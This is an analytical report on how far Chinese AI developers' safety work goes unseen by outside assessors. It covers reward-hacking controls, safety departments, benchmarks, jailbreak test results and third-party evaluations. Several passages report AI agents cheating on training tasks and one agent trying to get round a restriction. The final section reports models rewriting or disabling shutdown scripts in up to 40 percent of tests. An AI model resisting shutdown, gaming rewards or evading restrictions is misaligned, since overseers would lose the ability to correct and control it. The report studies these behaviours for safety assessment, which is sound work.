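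DeepSeek responded mainly with access controls. One limits which files and channels an agent's processes can use, even when the agent has administrator rights inside the sandbox. Another blocks network traffic except to the services a task needs. Since agents also build many of the practice tasks, DeepSeek gives the builders separate accounts and deletes the data they leave behind before other agents attempt the tasks. Huang and colleagues say that no single mechanism can prevent all misbehaviour, and that these controls are not a general defence against destructive actions such as crashing the machine's operating system.

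This work is partly product security and partly quality control, because a company that rewards cheating ends up with a worse model. It also bears on loss of control, because people who study that risk want to know whether an agent will try to get round a restriction its developer has just imposed, and DeepSeek has described a case in which one tried. However, DeepSeek does not report how often its agents cheated or how much the controls reduced the cheating. The paper's experiments cover speed, memory use and similar matters. An assessor could credit DeepSeek with watching and restraining its agents during training, but not with showing that the restraints work.

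The paper also lists exploiting security vulnerabilities among the tasks DeepSeek runs in training and evaluation, so the company presumably has unpublished scores for its models' hacking ability, whether or not anyone there treats them as a measure of risk. It may already have run something close to a dangerous-capability evaluation for ordinary engineering reasons.

An English reader could have found all this in DeepSeek's own paper in September, but could easily have missed it. The abstract mentions reward hacking only in passing, and the discussion of misbehaviour takes up two short sections of a long paper on storage and computing. On 29 September, the Taiwanese trade publication DIGITIMES put the topic in a headline, *DeepSeek paper says AI agents are learning reward hacking during training* (2026).

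Xiaomi, the phone and car maker, describes similar work in its English report *MiMo-V2.6* (2026). In early experiments, its engineers noticed that the model tended towards reward hacking. In one common case, an agent that was supposed to repair a bug found the published fix and copied it. Xiaomi added training examples in which the model openly corrects such a mistake in its reasoning. It also used a separate "hack agent" to find weaknesses in the practice tasks, fixed them, and repeated the process until the hack agent could no longer cheat in any of the tasks. A more skilled agent might still find ways to cheat, but the procedure is specific enough for others to judge and copy. An assessor who looked only for a safety framework or a bioweapons test would miss this work.

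### ByteDance's new department

Language mattered more in the ByteDance case. On 13 October, Chinese media reported on an internal email from Seed, the company's AI research unit, about a new AI safety and alignment department. According to Lianhe Zaobao's *字节跳动设立AI安全与对齐部门 防范AI代理风险*, a Chinese-language article from Singapore, the department is called Seed Model-Alignment & Preparedness, and its head reports directly to the head of Seed. It will write rules for model behaviour, build evaluations and safeguards, monitor risks and work with outside testers. Its remit includes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from advanced models.

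Seed then advertised for researchers on WeChat. It planned to hire ten initially, in Beijing, Shanghai and San Jose, California, according to IT Masters Mag's *ByteDance crea equipo de seguridad de AI*, a Spanish-language article based on the post and a Reuters report. The News International's English-language *China's ByteDance makes major AI safety push with global hiring drive* adds that Seed promised the team computing resources comparable to those of its frontier-model teams. It describes the focus as catastrophic risk but does not mention chemical or biological weapons, or what happened to ByteDance's existing safety staff.

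Lianhe Zaobao reports that ByteDance's safety department takes over a Responsible AI team and part of the team behind the chat models, so ByteDance had people working on safety before it announced the department. The article also says that Chinese developers have mostly kept safety and alignment work within their general security and compliance operations. An outsider looking for an alignment team would have trouble finding one there, and might wrongly conclude that nobody did the work.

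But compliance staff mostly do what the rules require, so the hidden work in such departments is more likely to be content safety than frontier-risk evaluation. ByteDance's decision to create a department explicitly responsible for weapons risks suggests that those risks received less attention under the earlier arrangement, though it doesn't prove that nobody had tested for them.

The four cases compare as follows:

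| Practice | What an English-only reader could find | Concordia's newsletter |
|---|---|---|
| Staged release of GLM-5.3 | Z.ai's own posts and American press coverage, from 14 August | 10 September |
| DeepSeek's controls on reward hacking | DeepSeek's own paper in September, and a trade-press article on 29 September | 15 October |
| ByteDance's safety department | Press coverage soon after 13 October, with less detail than in Chinese | 15 October |
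| Limits on Kimi's hacking ability | Press coverage of Moonshot's announcement, in October | 29 October |

In each case an English-only reader could have learned the main fact, and Z.ai and DeepSeek had supplied it in English themselves. But an English-language newsletter chose to feature these four practices, and news that interests foreigners is more likely to reach the English press. The same check on a random sample of Chinese company documents might give quite different results.

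### Documents that appear mainly in Chinese

Much of the safety material that appears mainly in Chinese comes from state bodies and industry groups. One of the most active is the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. In February 2026, CAICT released a new version of its AI Safety Benchmark. According to AI Safety in China, the earlier version covered content, resistance to attacks and the safety of applications. The new one adds agents, industries such as energy and finance, and frontier risks including deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields.

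ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that CAICT also evaluates models and products, and invites Chinese companies to register. But CAICT has usually published the results without names, so a developer could do well on one of its tests and get no credit from any outside assessor, even one who reads Chinese. Companies could solve this problem by announcing their own results.

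So far this probably hides little testing for frontier risk. CAICT's published results for 2025 covered only hallucinations and the security of coding models. Its first results for 2026 covered agents that run on users' devices. These agents rarely produced harmful content, but many struggled to refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. The tests CAICT announced for the first half of 2026 covered only part of the new benchmark, and according to the newsletter, it was unclear when CAICT would test the full range of frontier risks.

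Some of these documents reach unflattering conclusions. In late 2025 a state-affiliated think tank tested coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks, according to an earlier issue of AI Safety in China. In a separate report, the same think tank accepted that very advanced AI could escape human control but ranked this as a medium-to-low priority for governance because it considered such an escape unlikely in the near future. If companies share that view, it would help explain why so few publish tests for loss of control.

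TC260, the standards committee, set up a working group on AI safety in March 2026. The group's chair, Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, called for anticipating frontier risks at its first meeting. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* summarises a later TC260 report on agents, which deals mainly with data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread from one system to another, but also includes limits on an agent's autonomy and ways to intervene. The committee proposes eight new standards, and one on a basic security framework is likely to come first. These plans may change what companies have to do, but they don't document any company's existing practices.

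Sorted by kind of safety work, the Chinese documents look like this:

| Document | Kind of safety work | What it shows about a named company |
|---|---|---|
| National standard GB/T 45654-2025 | Mainly content safety | DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and MiniMax helped draft it |
| CAICT's AI Safety Benchmark 2.0 | All three kinds | Nothing, as long as CAICT withholds the names |
| TC260's report on agents | Mostly product security, with some loss of control | Nothing about current practice |
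| Framework for securing the agent software OpenClaw | Product security | Ant Group worked on it with Tsinghua University |
| Seed's recruitment post | Product security and frontier risk | ByteDance plans research and testing |
| DeepSeek's withdrawn policy summary | Frontier risk | The company has written rules for releasing weights |

The last row is the best example of frontier-risk material that an assessor could miss, although DeepSeek set out rules in it rather than test results. Companies' descriptions in the CAC's algorithm register add little.

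A careful reader of the Chinese-language disclosures would therefore learn more about each company's rules, staff and participation in standards, and would score the companies slightly higher on organisation and content safety. They would find much less to add on dangerous-capability evaluations.

### Pledges and their follow-up

Seventeen companies made safety commitments in December 2024 through the AI Industry Alliance, a Chinese industry association. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment has written of "a surprising consensus" on safeguards among leading developers in China and the United States. In China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), Colville agrees that a consensus would be welcome but objects that the Party's goals for AI constrain what individual Chinese companies and scientists can do. The companies could help settle the argument by publishing what they did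 after signing.

The Alliance has since organised a second pledge, on the safety of agents, which thirteen companies signed in early February 2026, according to AI Safety in China. When OpenClaw, a program that lets AI agents act on a user's computer, spread quickly in China soon afterwards, the Alliance began collecting good practices from cloud providers and testing their security. This is the closest thing to follow-up that the newsletter describes, but it is mostly product security and does not record which signatories kept which promises. To check this, an assessor would need at least the name of the company, the model, the test and the result.

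The Seoul Commitments are easier to check, because signatories promised to publish their safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Z.ai, then called Zhipu, was the only Chinese company among the first sixteen signatories, and MiniMax and 01.AI joined later. METR's 2025 collection of published frameworks contained none from a Chinese developer. A framework published in Chinese would have met the commitment, but a confidential filing with a regulator would not, because it isn't public.

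Both sets of promises are weak evidence of unpublished safety work, because a company that had kept them could easily show it in a short summary.

### What translators choose

English-speaking assessors rely on a handful of people to tell them what is in the Chinese documents. Concordia AI is probably the most useful for frontier risk. In July 2026 it published a new edition of its *State of AI Safety in China*, with an interactive website, and it publishes a newsletter between editions. In September the newsletter reported that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and the combination of AI with biology as risks. An assessor who read only company websites would miss that change in official priorities.

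Concordia's annual report also shows why national safety research is a poor guide to any one company's practices. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on frontier safety over the previous six months, on subjects such as misuse in biology and chemistry and how to test models for power-seeking. Eleven research groups wrote a substantial share of them. These papers show that China has people who could run such tests, but not that DeepSeek or MiniMax asked them to, so a scorecard that graded companies on this research would credit them for other institutions' work.

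Because Concordia's newsletter is about AI safety, it will naturally report a developer's new safety department and pass over the many launches with no safety news, so its readers may overestimate how common safety work is. However, Concordia does not seem to favor good news. In the same issue that described CAICT's new frontier tests, it also pointed out that CAICT's published results had become narrower the year before. In May 2026, Concordia reported that safety against loss of control had stagnated, based on its own tests of models.

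Lingua Sinica's *China Chatbot 26*, part of a newsletter from China Media Project, disputes an argument by Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American developer Anthropic, that China cares about the same AI safety risks as he does. It argues that much of the safety testing the CAC requires concerns agreement with the Party's own definitions. It also describes an official meeting on AI governance attended by Tencent, Baidu, Huawei and JD.com. The published account of the meeting was brief, and even a complete translation of such a document would give an assessor almost nothing to grade.

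Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, lets readers of his newsletter ChinAI vote on what he translates, and they chose CAICT's announcement of its 2026 evaluations. The vote favors what foreigners already find interesting, so a company's routine report on filtering its training data would probably lose. Translators also choose which parts of a document to cover. Ding's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* concentrates on the report's key takeaways, which is sensible for a weekly newsletter but may leave out the paragraph an assessor needs.

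The choice of English words also affects what an assessor finds. Ding translates *anquan* as "safety/security", which keeps both meanings. AI Safety in China's English list of TC260's six priorities for 2026 uses "security" for four and "safety" for two, although the Chinese presumably uses *anquan* for all six. Someone searching the translation for "safety" would find the items on agents and guardrails but miss those on grading AI applications by risk and judging how mature a company's protections are. To compare companies, the assessor would have to read the Chinese originals and check what each item requires.

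## What developers disclose when reviewers, investors and interviewers ask

A company that hasn't published its safety work may still describe it to someone who asks. Journal reviewers can hold up a paper until they get an answer, investors can refuse to buy shares, and a research group can give better marks to companies that complete its questionnaire. Their questions test the undercounting claim more directly than a search of public documents does, because the answers can reveal unpublished work.

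The date of the work matters. If a company ran a test only because a reviewer asked, earlier assessors who found nothing had not missed anything. The consequences of a false answer matter too. A company that exaggerates in a voluntary questionnaire risks some embarrassment, while one that exaggerates in a share prospectus may have to compensate investors.

### DeepSeek and the reviewers at *Nature*

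In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. The accompanying preprint described some training for harmlessness but gave no safety test results. In September *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version, apparently making R1 the first major language model to go through peer review. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, DeepSeek responded to the reviewers' comments by clarifying several points, including the kinds of training data it used and the model's safety. One reviewer, Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, said it will be very hard for outsiders to judge whether developers' systems pose risks unless developers share much of this process publicly.

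The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025) includes a safety report of about eleven pages, which begins with the filter around DeepSeek's own service. The service checks each user question against a list of keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the exchange to another DeepSeek model, V3, along with eleven written standards, and uses V3's verdict to decide whether to withdraw the answer. A dangerous question that contained none of the keywords would therefore never reach V3. The standards prohibit advice on hacking and on making weapons or controlled biochemicals, as well as discrimination, invented bank details, earthquake predictions and instructions for getting around network restrictions.

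Companies prepare much the same material for a CAC filing. DeepSeek published an English summary of its version, leaving out the keywords and most of the questions. It evidently thought it could do so even though the filing is confidential.

DeepSeek then reports several tests of R1, with and without the filter. For its in-house test, staff wrote 20 questions in Chinese on each of 28 kinds of harm and translated them into English, for a total of 1,120. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to judge the answers and found that it agreed with human judges more than 95 percent of the time on a sample. They also translated questions into 50 languages. To test jailbreaks, which are instructions meant to get a model to answer questions it would normally refuse, they combined the questions with 2,232 templates. HarmBench, in the first row of the table, is a public collection of harmful requests.

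| Test | R1 without the filter | R1 with the filter | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench: safe answers | 35.0% | 89.3% | 83.3% |
| In-house questions: unsafe answers | 25.2% | 8.5% | 10.7% |
| In-house questions with jailbreaks: unsafe answers | 85.9% | 4.3% | 26.2% |
| 50 languages: safety score | 74.2% | 85.9% | 88.3% |

The unfiltered model, which is the version people download, did badly on the jailbreak test, and DeepSeek advises developers who build services on R1 to add a similar filter. Few companies would choose to advertise such a result, so its inclusion makes the rest of the report more believable.

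DeepSeek's explanation of the HarmBench score is less convincing. DeepSeek attributes the score to requests for copyrighted material, such as song lyrics, which R1 failed to refuse. But only about a quarter of the text questions in the standard version of HarmBench concern copyright, and the unfiltered model failed 65 percent of the test, so R1 must have answered many other harmful requests.

### Which tests came before the review

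The filter was running in DeepSeek's own services, so DeepSeek probably hadn't built it for the reviewers. The public benchmark results are easier to date, because DeepSeek took the scores for four of its six benchmarks from HELM, a Stanford testing platform, in April 2025. Those four tests were Stanford's and already public, so they cannot count as unseen work by DeepSeek.

DeepSeek ran the remaining tests itself. It compared R1 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in late February 2025, so at least the comparisons came after R1's release. DeepSeek could have tested R1 earlier and added the rival models later. It says it built the in-house questions to monitor the model's overall safety, which suggests it uses them regularly. The language and jailbreak tests extend those questions, so DeepSeek must have built them afterwards, perhaps for the reviewers.

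The in-house questions are therefore the best candidate for work that existed in January 2025 but that a reader of the preprint would have missed. They mostly concern content safety. The 28 kinds of harm include pornography, gambling, religious discrimination, academic misconduct and threats to national security.

The safety report contains no dangerous-capability evaluation. Its cybercrime questions test whether R1 will agree to help, but not whether its help would work. The reviewers had given DeepSeek a reason to discuss safety, and the supplement, at more than 70 pages, had room for the results of a bioweapons or hacking test. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, a post about a critical commentary on the study, lists limited safety evaluations among the study's weaknesses.

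Peer review had a lasting effect on what assessors could find. The *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, draws on the supplement for its account of R1's training data. But DeepSeek did not routinely disclose this much. It released V3.2 less than three months after the *Nature* article, and *The problem with DeepSeek*, published in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, observed that the company did not appear to have tested the model for safety before release. Transformer wrote "appear" because DeepSeek might have tested V3.2 without telling anyone.

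### An evaluation DeepSeek reportedly kept private

DeepSeek may have done that with an earlier model. In *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*, Chang and Hsiao relay a report in the Hong Kong newspaper South China Morning Post that the company had quietly completed an evaluation of frontier risks. The newspaper relied on unnamed sources. Nobody obtained a comment from DeepSeek, and the evaluation's scope and timing remain unknown.

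A short article on the website of the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC gives slightly more detail. Citing one person familiar with the matter, it names two subjects, self-replication and the ability to carry out cyberattacks. Neither concerns biological weapons. The article is a weak source and appears to repeat the same story, so it does not confirm it. The details are plausible, though, given the hacking tasks in DeepSeek's later infrastructure paper and the risks named in its withdrawn policy.

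This is the most direct testimony that a Chinese developer has done frontier-risk work that assessors could not see. It also weakens the argument from DeepSeek's silence in *Nature*. The story was circulating before the end of 2025, around the time the article came out. DeepSeek may have done the evaluation after the reviewers had finished, or done it earlier and left it out even though they had asked about safety. If DeepSeek left it out, a company's failure to mention a test when asked would be weaker evidence that it had never run one.

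Chang and Hsiao attribute companies' secrecy about AI risks to caution in Beijing. Since the written rules don't forbid publication, that caution would have to reach companies through informal pressure or their own guesses about what officials want. Companies would then be more reluctant to publish alarming results than reassuring ones, and more reluctant to publish a claim that a model can copy itself than a report on how often it produces insults, which DeepSeek did publish.

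### Z.ai's answers to a questionnaire

For its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute sent companies a survey on matters that public documents often leave out, such as external testing, internal use of new models, and whistleblower protection. Five of the nine companies replied: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai. Most questions were multiple choice, and the Institute printed the replies in an appendix.

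Z.ai answered that it had not published an official safety framework "(yet)". The "yet" was part of the option it selected, so it wasn't a promise to publish one. When asked about teams working mainly on technical safety research, Z.ai named only a Safety Center with more than ten technical staff. The Institute had asked companies to distinguish immediate product safety from research on longer-term problems, and Z.ai put the Safety Center entirely under immediate product safety. The center's staff work on jailbreak prevention, classifiers that detect unsafe content, and controls for the online service. Anthropic named teams for alignment science, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and testing frontier risks.

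Z.ai also said that it had not commissioned any independent organisation to test its latest model for dangerous capabilities before release. The survey form listed that model as GLM-4.6, but other companies answered for newer models than the form listed, so Z.ai may have been answering for GLM-5. In another answer, Z.ai said that the released version of its flagship model was the same one that went through its final round of safety evaluations. This implies that a final round took place, but Z.ai did not describe it.

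Some of the answers do reveal unpublished work. Z.ai said it had an internal plan for keeping artificial general intelligence controllable and beneficial. It had not published the plan because the field was developing quickly and many uncertainties remained. It also claimed all five listed elements of an emergency response:

- the ability to return to an earlier version of a model worldwide within 12 hours, which it had tested in the past year
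- the ability to tighten safeguards or restrict particular functions quickly, also tested in the past year
- at least one full live emergency drill in the past year
- a written plan with a named incident commander and staff on duty around the clock
- a 24-hour procedure for contacting government agencies about particular risks, such as biological or cyber risks

The last item is especially relevant because it describes a channel between a Chinese developer and the state that is separate from the CAC filing, so an assessor would not learn of it from the filing register. The Institute credited Z.ai with "some meaningful incident-response infrastructure". But Z.ai ticked every box and supplied no documents, while OpenAI and Anthropic answered the same question with explanations or links. Z.ai's answer could reflect either good preparation or a generous self-assessment.

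Judging by the layout of the Institute's table, Z.ai is also the company that chose "Regulator-only notification", although the answer could be Anthropic's. The question was whether the company had a formal written policy to notify outside authorities when tests show that a model exceeds its own "unacceptable-risk" threshold. If the answer is Z.ai's, it would be good evidence for confidential reporting as a practice, because the company would have a written rule for telling the state, but not the public, about a dangerous model. The answer would also be puzzling, because the question defined the threshold as one set by the company's own safety framework, and Z.ai had not published a framework. Z.ai might have an internal framework with such a threshold, or it might have been thinking of its general duty to cooperate with regulators. Either way, the answer doesn't show that Z.ai has ever tested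 a model against a threshold or notified anyone.

The layout likewise suggests that Z.ai reported task-specific fine-tuning, one of the more demanding kinds of test, in which a developer deliberately trains a model to do something dangerous and then measures how good it becomes. This matters most for open-weight models, because users can retrain them. The company ticked "Partial" and named one area, "Deceptive alignment / Autonomy", which concerns models that pretend to share their developer's goals or act without human direction. If the answer is Z.ai's, it did some frontier-risk testing but none of this kind on biology, chemistry or cyberattacks. OpenAI had run such tests on biological and cyber capabilities for its open-weight model gpt-oss and published the findings in a paper, whereas the survey answer doesn't include the model tested, the method or the results.

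Z.ai apparently also described its controls on internal use. The answers mention a formal process for managing risks such as scheming (a model secretly pursuing its own goals) and cyberattacks, with looser requirements than for public release. The company logs internal use for at least 30 days and monitors it for abnormal activity. Because a model used only inside the company needs no filing, the CAC may know nothing about these controls. In its summary, the Institute praises Z.ai for reducing threats from internal deployment, which supports attributing the answers to Z.ai.

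The reviewers had all these answers when they gave Z.ai a D-, so this index did not leave them out. A scorecard based only on public documents would have omitted the emergency drill, the internal plan and the controls on internal use. It would have omitted very little testing for severe misuse, because Z.ai claimed very little of it.

### Companies that did not reply

Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek did not return the survey, and neither did xAI in the United States or Mistral in France. One of the three Chinese companies replied, compared with four of the five American ones, counting Google DeepMind as American. The sample is too small to show much about national habits.

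The Future of Life Institute counts engagement with the survey as one of its 37 indicators, so a company can lose marks by not replying. A company with strong unpublished work would have even more reason to reply, because it could tick a box for external testing or emergency drills without revealing any results. Failing to reply is therefore some evidence that a company has little to report.

But a company might also not reply because it regards the survey as part of a political campaign, since the Institute also grades companies on whether they endorsed a public statement on superintelligence. Chinese companies may also be reluctant to tell an American organisation about weapons-related tests. Silence is a poor guide to what a company has done. Alibaba did not reply to the survey, but the Institute found that it disclosed more than its peers about its models' tendency to behave in misaligned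 ways, and that both the Qwen team and Alibaba's security team worked on safety.

DeepSeek's refusal is harder to excuse if the newspaper story is true. The survey asked whether companies had tested their models by training them to do dangerous tasks, in areas including cyberattacks and autonomy. DeepSeek could have mentioned any such work in general terms. Either it had nothing that fitted the questions, or it preferred a low grade to revealing that it had tested for these dangers.

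### What listing documents can establish

Z.ai and MiniMax have both issued documents for share listings in Hong Kong, which must describe the company's business, its regulatory position and the main risks to investors. Under Hong Kong law, the company and its directors may have to compensate investors who lose money because of an untrue statement in a prospectus, and those who authorised the prospectus can face criminal charges. An omission can count as an untrue statement if it makes the document misleading. The banks that sponsor a listing must also check what the company tells them.

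A specific factual claim in a prospectus is therefore more reliable than the same claim in a questionnaire. The best example is a statement that a chatbot has completed its filing. Without the filing, the service could lose access to the Chinese market, so investors would care if the statement were false, and anyone can check it against the CAC's public list. Figures for safety staff or spending would be similarly reliable if the company defined them clearly. A combined total would not help much, because "safety" could include both a team that deletes illegal posts and a team that tests for loss of control.

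Legal liability adds little credibility to vague claims, because a company is unlikely to be sued for calling its safety system "comprehensive". Risk warnings also need careful reading, because lawyers include them to protect the company from liability. A warning that a model might produce harmful content does not mean that the company has measured how often it does.

A prospectus's silence on frontier risk would also be weak evidence that the company never tested for it. The law requires disclosure of facts that matter to investors, and a company could reasonably decide that a bioweapons test with no effect on sales or regulation was not one of them. Prospectuses are still a good place to look for filings, fines and staff.

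### What people told visitors in Shanghai

Interviews can fill some of these gaps, because people sometimes say in private what their company would not put in writing. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes what four experts learned at the July 2026 World AI Conference, a large annual event in Shanghai, and in related research. The Asia Society, an American organisation that works on relations with Asia, published the report.

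Alvin Wang Graylin reports that China's frontier labs generally treat safety as a compliance obligation rather than a research priority. Contacts close to the regulators told him that "safety" in practice meant security and information control. Misuse involving chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons received comparatively little attention. The labs gave little or no priority to loss of control, though some safety institutions were taking more interest in it. Developers followed the government's rules and already found them burdensome.

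If this is right, most of the unseen work should be content safety. Z.ai's description of its Safety Center is consistent with this, as is what Chinese lawyers told Bit Wise. The Future of Life Institute made a similar but harsher judgement about Chinese companies' plans for highly advanced AI, describing their deference to government guidance as "complete passivity".

Graylin does not name the people he spoke to, say how many there were or identify their companies, so readers cannot tell whether his summary of the labs reflects agreement across several developers or the views of a few people at one. The people who talk to an American think tank at a conference may also not be the engineers who test models. A policy manager could honestly say that safety means compliance without knowing what a small team had recently tried on a new model.

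Several of the people who spoke to Graylin said that American limits on chip sales harm safety because labs short of computing power are more likely to cut corners. They want the limits lifted, so they had a reason to emphasise the harm. However, the claim also reflects badly on their own industry, and people rarely invent weaknesses that foreigners might use against them. It is plausible that labs test less when computing power is scarce, but Graylin and colleagues give no example of a test that a lab skipped for this reason.

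Insiders' accounts can be incomplete. On the same visit, lab leaders told Graylin that they had felt no government pressure to stop releasing open weights. Yet Reuters and the Financial Times reported that month that officials were considering tighter export controls on advanced models and had met major technology companies about restricting foreign access to them. Graylin suggests that the labs may not have been told, the government may have been divided, or officials may have had a narrower restriction in mind. If lab leaders can be uninformed or guarded about a policy that affects their whole business, they can also be uninformed or guarded about safety tests.

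Paul Triolo, who attended the same conference, took a more favourable view. He describes a growing network of Chinese institutions that evaluate AI systems, and considers the Shanghai AI Laboratory perhaps the most technically capable of them. The laboratory runs OpenCompass, a platform with hundreds of benchmarks, and studies subjects such as the safety of AI in robots and scientific research. Triolo says it now treats safety mainly as an engineering problem that needs testing throughout a model's development, rather than mainly as content moderation or compliance. Like Sheehan, he thinks the Chinese idea of *anquan* is beginning to broaden.

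Triolo's and Graylin's accounts could both be right. Graylin was describing commercial labs, while most of Triolo's evidence comes from research institutes. The institutes may be getting better at testing for frontier risks while the companies still do mainly what the rules require. In October, after both men's visits, ByteDance decided to set up a safety department whose remit includes weapons risks, which may be a sign that companies are changing too.

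The institutes' work counts towards a developer's record only if the developer took part. Triolo sees little public evidence that the Shanghai laboratory can legally demand early access to models from companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek or Z.ai, or that its findings automatically affect regulatory approval. A developer could still invite the laboratory to test its models and keep the results private, though Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute that it had commissioned no such test.

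## What tests of released Chinese models show

Outsiders can test how a released model behaves even if its developer keeps its own test results private. For example, anyone with an account or a copy of the weights can check whether a model has been trained to refuse requests for malware by asking it for some. Assessors can therefore look for evidence of safety work without relying on what a company publishes, files or says in a survey. The Future of Life Institute already uses some benchmark results in its Index.

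Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and published no results on how well the model refused dangerous requests or resisted hijacking (injection attacks on an agent). The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that tests AI models, then tested it. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model refused most openly malicious hacking requests and that none of the publicly available hijacking attacks succeeded against it. Z.ai had probably worked on these problems, but an assessor who read only company documents would have missed that work.

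The inference isn't certain, because a model can pick up caution from its training data. Developers often train new models on answers written by older ones, and a model trained on many of Claude's refusals may learn to refuse even if nobody planned it. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) alleges in a joint report that much of Chinese developers' apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. The committee wants to penalise such extraction, and its claim concerns capabilities, not refusals. Still, a developer that copied a model's capabilities could have picked up its refusals by accident.

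A lot of safety work doesn't change the model, so tests of the released model can't detect it. If a developer tests whether its model could help someone make a pathogen, decides that it couldn't, and releases it unchanged, the model will behave exactly like an untested one. DeepSeek's access controls for agents in training protect DeepSeek's own machines and aren't part of the released model. Testing GLM also can't show whether Z.ai held its emergency drill.

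Even safety work that changes a model can be hard to recognise. Moonshot removed hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data, but the model still beat its predecessor on Moonshot's hacking test. An outsider who tested both models would have seen hacking ability go up and might have concluded that Moonshot had done nothing, because only Moonshot had the unrestricted version for comparison.

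### Concordia's monitoring platform

Concordia AI also tests models through its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, whose first report covered the third quarter of 2025. In *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, Concordia says that the platform follows models from 15 developers around the world, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. It covers cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. Concordia applies the same tests to every developer's models and repeats them, whereas developers' own assessments use different methods and lack independent checks, and most outside testers assess a model only once.

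The platform measures what a model could do to cause harm and how safely it behaves, and combines the two in a Risk Index. A model can therefore get a low index because it has good safeguards or simply because it isn't very capable. An assessor can learn much about a developer's safety work only from the safety part of the score, and so shouldn't use the combined index to look for unseen work.

In its report on the first quarter of 2026, published on 29 May, Concordia AI found that safeguards against misuse had improved while safety against loss of control had stagnated. This is roughly what one would expect if developers were mostly extending their content-safety work. Teaching a model to refuse a question about nerve agents takes much the same staff and methods as teaching it to refuse one about making fake banknotes, but getting an agent to accept being shut down is a different problem.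 Concordia's platform also includes American developers, though, so Chinese filing rules can't be the only reason for the difference between the two results.

Concordia launched version 2.0 of the platform at the World AI Conference on 19 July. In an update on 12 August, it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. The index rises when models become more capable, even if their safeguards stay the same or improve a little, so the increase doesn't mean that developers were doing less safety work. The new version may also score models differently, which would make it risky to compare the August figures with those from May.

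### The test DeepSeek paid for

Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment*, published on 26 November 2026, is a much more detailed study of one model. It covers the August version of V4 Pro and compares it with the April version, GLM-5.3, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. DeepSeek commissioned the study. Concordia says that it designed, ran and interpreted the tests itself, that DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings, and that the two agreed the fee in advance. Concordia also does consulting and may hope for more commissions, though the results are not especially favourable to DeepSeek.

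The assessment covers the four areas of the monitoring platform plus harmful manipulation. In all five areas, V4 Pro's dangerous capabilities were below those of both the best closed model and the best open-weight model. Concordia was most concerned about hacking and biology. V4 Pro can help users find and exploit software vulnerabilities, but it could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It beat human baselines on some biology benchmarks and may help solve certain laboratory problems, such as working out why an experiment failed. It had considerable knowledge of chemistry, but less knowledge of hazardous compounds than the strongest model in the comparison.

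The safeguards were better than in April but still fairly easy to break. Concordia's adaptive jailbreaks, in which the attacker keeps changing the approach until something works, lowered the model's safety performance by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the area. Additional guardrails around the model restored 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. With the guardrails on, V4 Pro did at least as well as comparable open-weight models. *DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), from the French trade publication Le Monde Informatique, treats the results mainly as a problem for companies that host such models themselves, since they would have to supply the guardrails.

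The improvement since April may be the most useful finding for the undercounting claim. Within about four months, DeepSeek released a version that Concordia considers substantially safer, so DeepSeek was probably working on safety in the meantime. Its technical report on V4.1-Flash, which followed in September, has no section on such work. An assessor who relied on that report would have given DeepSeek no credit for safety work that an outside tester could detect.

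The commissioned test is not itself something assessors had missed. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, the day after the date in V4 Pro's version number, so Concordia probably made at least that comparison after DeepSeek had finished its model. Language was not a barrier either, since Concordia put an English summary of the result on its website. *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (Stan, 2026) reported on it two days later.

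Published and third-party safety tests appear to be a recent practice among Chinese developers. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports that SemiAnalysis, which counted releases up to 15 September, found no frontier text model from a major Chinese developer with published tests for hacking, biology and loss of control. DeepSeek now has such tests for one model, published after its release. Metro Libre's *DeepSeek encarga a una consultora externa una evaluación*, which relays the South China Morning Post, adds that Concordia worked with Z.ai in September on the risks of its open-weight models. Tencent brought in Fangcun AI and Alice, an Israeli-American start-up, to examine its Hy4 model. Z.ai's statement in the Future of Life Institute's survey that it had commissioned no outside test of its latest model was out of date within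 a few months.

### Shutdown tests and models that notice them

Concordia also tested whether V4 Pro would let itself be shut down. The model rewrote the shutdown script in 40 percent of the relevant cases without guardrails and in 12 percent with them. Fangcun had found a similar result a month earlier when it tested a different model, V4.1 Flash, through DeepSeek's public programming interface. The Pakistani news site Geo.tv reported that V4.1 Flash disabled the shutdown software in 39 percent of tests after a warning that shutdown was imminent, but in only 2 percent when Fangcun explicitly told it to allow the shutdown.

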